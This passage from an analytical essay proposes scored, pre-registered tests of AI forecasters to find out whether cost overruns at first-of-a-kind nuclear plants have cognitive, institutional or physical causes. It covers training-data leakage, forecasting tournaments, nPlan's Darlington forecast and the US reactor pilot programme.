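The organiser should also fix the list of faults beforehand, since a forecaster could otherwise name thousands of possible problems and claim to have foreseen everything. The list should include faults that similar plants avoided and an entry for "a costly fault not listed here". The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

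Suppose that four of 20 listed faults occur. A forecaster who knows only that about a fifth of such faults usually occur, and so gives each a 20% chance, gets a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better). Another who gives 60% to the four that occur and 10% to the rest scores 0.04. The first forecaster could set a sensible budget, but only the second could help engineers correct the design before construction.

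The physical share can look too large for two reasons. Some data may seem physical only because managers skipped a cheap test that would have provided it. Such data should not count as physical, so the organiser should record when each test first became possible and what it would have cost. A better forecaster might also have foreseen some of the faults counted as physical, which would move them to the cognitive group, so the measured physical share is an upper limit.

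### Why AI forecasters do badly as judges of the past

The test would be quickest to run on finished projects, but if an AI model was trained on recent text, its training data may include their outcomes. A model given EDF's 2007 plans for Flamanville 3, for example, has probably also been trained on reports of the reactor's faulty welds.

Telling a language model to ignore outcomes it saw in training only partly works. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, some about events in their training data and some about later events. The models did much better on the earlier events, and an instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap. Models trained to reason at length had larger gaps than the others, although their written reasoning showed slightly fewer signs of remembered outcomes, so reading a model's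 reasoning is a poor way to detect recall.

The later questions might have been harder. To check this, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions about the last quarter of 2024. A DeepSeek model whose training data covered that period had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that neither could have seen, the two did about equally well.

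Web search can give a forecasting model more information from after a question opened, even when results are filtered by date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used Google's date filter to look for pages published before each of 393 questions opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41% a page gave away the answer. One page about North Korean missiles was dated 2017, but its owners had updated it until 2023. On 93 questions with such a giveaway, a model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with strongly revealing ones. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Daniel Paleka and colleagues point out that the ranking of results can also leak later information, because a search limited to 2022 still uses today's search engine.

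One remedy is to train models only on old text. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of models with strict cutoff dates. A similar model with a 2007 cutoff could assess the Flamanville file without hindsight. Any fault it predicted would have been foreseeable, but it might miss others only because it is weak. The paper accordingly describes its models' accuracy as a conservative lower bound. Clean cutoffs are also hard to achieve. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that a model with a supposed cutoff of 1930 seemed to have learned who was president in 1936.

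Frozen copies of web pages solve the search problem but don't prevent hindsight from biasing the choice of documents. Someone who assembles a project's file afterward knows which memo turned out to matter, and may include it for that reason. The forecaster then gets a much clearer warning than the managers, who had to find the memo among thousands of others.

### Few projects and closed files

Most technologies have only a handful of first plants. If forecast errors vary by about 40 points from project to project, as they did in the transport estimates, ten projects give the average error only to within about 25 points either way. A hundred would narrow that to 8 points, but nobody has that many comparable first plants. Research on central banks also has too few cases. In *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of models that read the banks' statements, a single year had too few varied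 outcomes to show whether a model remembered particular quarters.

The organiser can get more data from each project by asking about intermediate milestones, such as whether a pump will pass its factory test by March. A large plant has hundreds of these, but they are not independent, because one late drawing can delay fifty of them. A hundred milestones at one plant therefore provide far less evidence than a hundred plants.

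Owners also keep the most useful documents secret, as RAND found with chemical companies. An AI forecaster could help, because an owner could run it on the company's own computers and release only the forecasts and scores. But the owners with the most embarrassing files would still be the least likely to take part.

### Forecasts registered before construction

Forecasters can reduce these obstacles by registering their predictions with an independent body before construction starts. The outcome then cannot be in a model's training data, and nobody can choose the documents based on how the project ended. Registration also stops forecasters from publishing only their successes. However, Vogtle took more than ten years to build, and any AI that made a forecast at the start would be obsolete by the end. Forecasting intermediate milestones would give some results within months.

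A published forecast can also change the project. If an owner reads that the seals will probably crack and replaces them, the forecast will look wrong although it was useful. The organiser could keep all forecasts secret except safety warnings, or also send owners a randomly chosen half of the other warnings. If the problems that owners were warned about caused fewer delays than those kept secret, the experiment would show that foresight makes projects cheaper as well as better budgeted, which no test on finished projects can establish.

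### Results from forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments use questions about future events, so AI systems can't answer from memory, and their results in these tournaments have improved quickly. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were not statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. The accuracy of the best system, from the company Cassi AI, did not differ significantly from theirs (p = 0.41).

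The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* rejects the claim of parity for this reason. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges that the extrapolation is a weakness and plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

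Metaculus, a forecasting website, compared a team of its best human forecasters with a team of the best AI systems on the same questions about future events in each quarter from the third of 2024 to the second of 2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the humans won every quarter, and by more in the last than in the first. But on 5 September 2026 an AI won the site's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The cup ranks individual entrants, so it doesn't show how AI systems now compare with a team of the best human forecasters.

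Construction forecasts are harder than most tournament questions. A ten-year project needs long-range forecasting, and finding the root cause of an overrun needs causal forecasting, such as estimating what a plant would have cost if the designers had finished the drawings first. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, lists both among the abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated in AI forecasters. About a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than on ordinary ones. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing causal forecasts with a strategy computer game, where they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. Real construction projects can't be rerun this way.

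Forecasters also have a poor record on AI progress, where past rates have been a bad guide. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, within the year. A first-of-a-kind plant also lacks a dependable past rate, so forecasters' good tournament results may not carry over to it.

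### Forecasts of construction schedules

The closest thing to the forecasting test so far is *AI for Capital Project Delivery* by nPlan, a company that sells schedule forecasts. It presents forecasts for several unfinished projects, made with a model trained on more than 780,000 past schedules. One is the first BWRX-300, a 300-megawatt reactor that Ontario Power Generation (OPG) is building at Darlington in Canada. nPlan rebuilt the schedule from OPG's filings with the energy regulator. The company expects the reactor to start operating on 12 August 2032, 840 days later than OPG's working plan, and gives that plan a 1% chance of success.

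On 10 November 2026, OPG said that the reactor would miss its public target of October 2030 and its budget of C$7.7 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *OPG* (2026). nPlan appears to have forecast this correctly, but its page does not date the forecast, so a reader cannot tell whether it came before the announcement. OPG has not yet published a new date or cost. Nine of the project's milestones have passed, and nPlan says its forecast was closer than OPG's plan on six of them, but if coin tosses decided which was closer, nPlan would do at least that well about one time in four.

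nPlan also says that it predicted more than 85% of delays of over a month, and that nine in ten of the delays it predicted came true. Those figures mean little without the share of all activities that finished late. If nine in ten did, a program that called every activity late would catch all the delays and be right nine times in ten.

The Darlington delay is hard to assign to one cause. OPG blames unfinished engineering by the reactor's supplier, GE Vernova Hitachi, on a "first-of-a-kind" design. The supplier also points to procurement, construction, inflation and geopolitical risks. Rzeczpospolita's *Mały atom łapie opóźnienie w Kanadzie* (2026), a Polish newspaper report, dates the construction licence to April 2025, so the design was still unfinished a year and a half later. As at Flamanville, starting before the drawings were ready is an institutional or cognitive cause, unless the engineers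 are behind because tests turned up something unexpected, which would be a physical cause. nPlan calculates that six decisions, such as preparing the commissioning team early, would recover 283 of the 840 days of delay.

Forecasters could register predictions for Darlington before mid-2027, when OPG expects to finish most of a new assessment of cost and schedule. They could do the same for later plants of the same design before builders pour concrete. In September 2026, American regulators approved a construction permit for one in Tennessee, and a Polish company plans to start another in 2032.

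### Predicted experiments and machines designed by software

AI systems have also predicted laboratory results, which bears more directly on physical causes. The best documented case is the forecast of about a 50% chance before NIF's first ignition, but it relied on earlier shots of almost the same design. In 2024 a team led by Xiaoliang Luo took 200 neuroscience research summaries, wrote a second version of each with a changed result, and asked language models and human experts which was real. The models chose correctly 81% of the time and the experts 63%. Choosing between two versions is easier than predicting a measurement from nothing, and a correct choice would not reveal an effect that neither version mentions.

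Working hardware is a stricter test. In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites with antennas whose bent-wire shape came from an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best. Engineers can simulate the radio waves around a small antenna very accurately, so the program could test its designs without building them. In 2024 the company LEAP 71 fired a 3D-printed rocket engine that its software had designed, and said the engine worked on the first attempt. The software applies rules and physical formulas written by engineers, and there are decades of test data on kerosene engines of this type.

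Both examples show that software can design working hardware where the physics is well understood. Neither involved a new physical regime like NIF's or the long chain of linked steps that made RAND's pioneer plants unreliable. In an evaluation relevant to first-of-a-kind projects, researchers would freeze the AI's design before any test, build both it and a human team's design for the same task, and report failures as well as successes.

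### The American reactor pilot programme

Another way to separate the causes is to change an institution while the physics stays the same. In May 2025 an American executive order directed the Department of Energy to approve at least three advanced reactors, with the aim of having them sustain a chain reaction (reach criticality) by 4 July 2026. Under its Reactor Pilot Program, the department authorises test reactors itself, so developers can build them without first getting a commercial licence from the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator.

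Four reactors met the date, according to POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026). The build times come from the developers.

| Reactor and developer | Route | Site | Critical on | Reported time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0, Antares | Pilot programme | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 June | – |
| Ward 250, Valar Atomics | Pilot programme | Utah San Rafael Energy Lab | 18 June | 9 months from an empty site |
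| Unity, Deployable Energy | Launch Pad, a separate department scheme | Idaho National Laboratory | 30 June | about 150 days from the start of the project |
| Critical Test Reactor, Aalo Atomics | Pilot programme | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 July | 8 months from breaking ground |

Whether a project met its target depends on the baseline, just as a budget overrun does. *Nuclear developers hit Trump's July 4 deadline* (Patteson, 2026) reported success on 1 July, after the third reactor started. If only the pilot programme counts, the third was Aalo's, which went critical 20 minutes after midnight on the last day. *The Race to Criticality* (2026) says the original order called for reactors outside the national laboratories, and by that standard only Ward 250 clearly qualifies.

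The department had chosen 11 projects for the programme in August 2025, so most of them missed the date. *The Race to Criticality* describes some developers as still a long way from a working reactor, but that alone does not show why. A delay caused by waiting for fuel or money supports a different explanation from one caused by a design that failed a test. The programme will provide much more evidence about causes if the department publishes the reasons for each delay.

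Yasir Arafat, Aalo's president, said that the hardest problem in nuclear power was "never the physics". The speed of the four start-ups is some evidence for his view, because the American industry had not designed, approved and started a reactor this fast in decades. Valar received final approval of its safety analysis on 23 April, and its reactor went critical eight weeks later.

But these reactors were easy to finish. Aalo's ran at almost no power, so it needed no working cooling system or turbine. Ward 250 is designed to produce 100 kilowatts of heat in its first tests, a tiny fraction of a commercial plant's output. The vibrating pipe at Olkiluoto and the leaking fuel at Taishan appeared only when water flowed through a full-size reactor. Valar made the same distinction: "Criticality proves the physics; power operations prove the engineering." It had said in May that its target for July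 was power operation, according to POWER's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026). *The Race to Criticality* reports that Valar began raising power on 23 June and ran a single Nvidia chip from the reactor on 1 July.

The programme also has no comparison group. The reactors were smaller than commercial ones, private investors were eager to pay, and the president had set a public deadline, so the new approval route can't fully explain the results. The developers have not given the cost figures needed to calculate an overrun. Aalo will still need the NRC's approval before it can sell its commercial plant, so part of the ordinary process has only been postponed.

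Aalo's next steps would make a good registered test, because a forecaster could commit now to a date for its first power-producing reactor. The company's chief executive expects to finish that reactor by the end of 2026 and generate electricity in 2027, but other company plans put construction and licensing in 2027 and demonstrations in 2028. Aalo is testing the nuclear core and the liquid sodium coolant separately at full scale before combining them, which should make it easier to trace a fault to its source.

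Microsoft claims that its AI tools cut the time Aalo spent on permitting by 92%. If independent evaluators confirmed this, it would show that AI can remove some institutional work, but not that regulators decide faster, because the figure measures the applicant's time.

### Which results would favour which account

| Account | Result of the forecasting test | Result of the pilot programme |
|---|---|---|
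| Cognitive | Forecasts from the approval documents come close to the final cost and pick out most of the serious faults, and test data improve them little | Developers miss dates that a forecaster with their plans and the record of earlier reactors had already called unrealistic |
| Institutional | Forecasts improve mainly when the organiser releases licensing, supplier and contract records | Reactors reach full power on time and on budget, while similar ones on the ordinary route take years longer |
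| Physical | Several strong forecasters miss the same faults until they see test data, and newer models do no better | Reactors go critical quickly but stall at higher power because of leaks, corrosion or vibration that smaller tests did not reveal |

Some results would be ambiguous. If every forecaster misses a fault, it may have been unknowable, or they may all have missed it because they learned from the same text. If forecasts improve only after the organiser releases results from a cheap test that nobody ran in time, the improvement fits both the physical and institutional accounts. A pilot reactor that stalls for lack of fuel supports the institutional account but doesn't show whether the reactor would have worked.

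The most likely ambiguous result is that a forecaster predicts the total cost well but the individual faults badly, as RAND's equation did for chemical plants. That would support the cognitive explanation of the overrun but the physical explanation of the cost.
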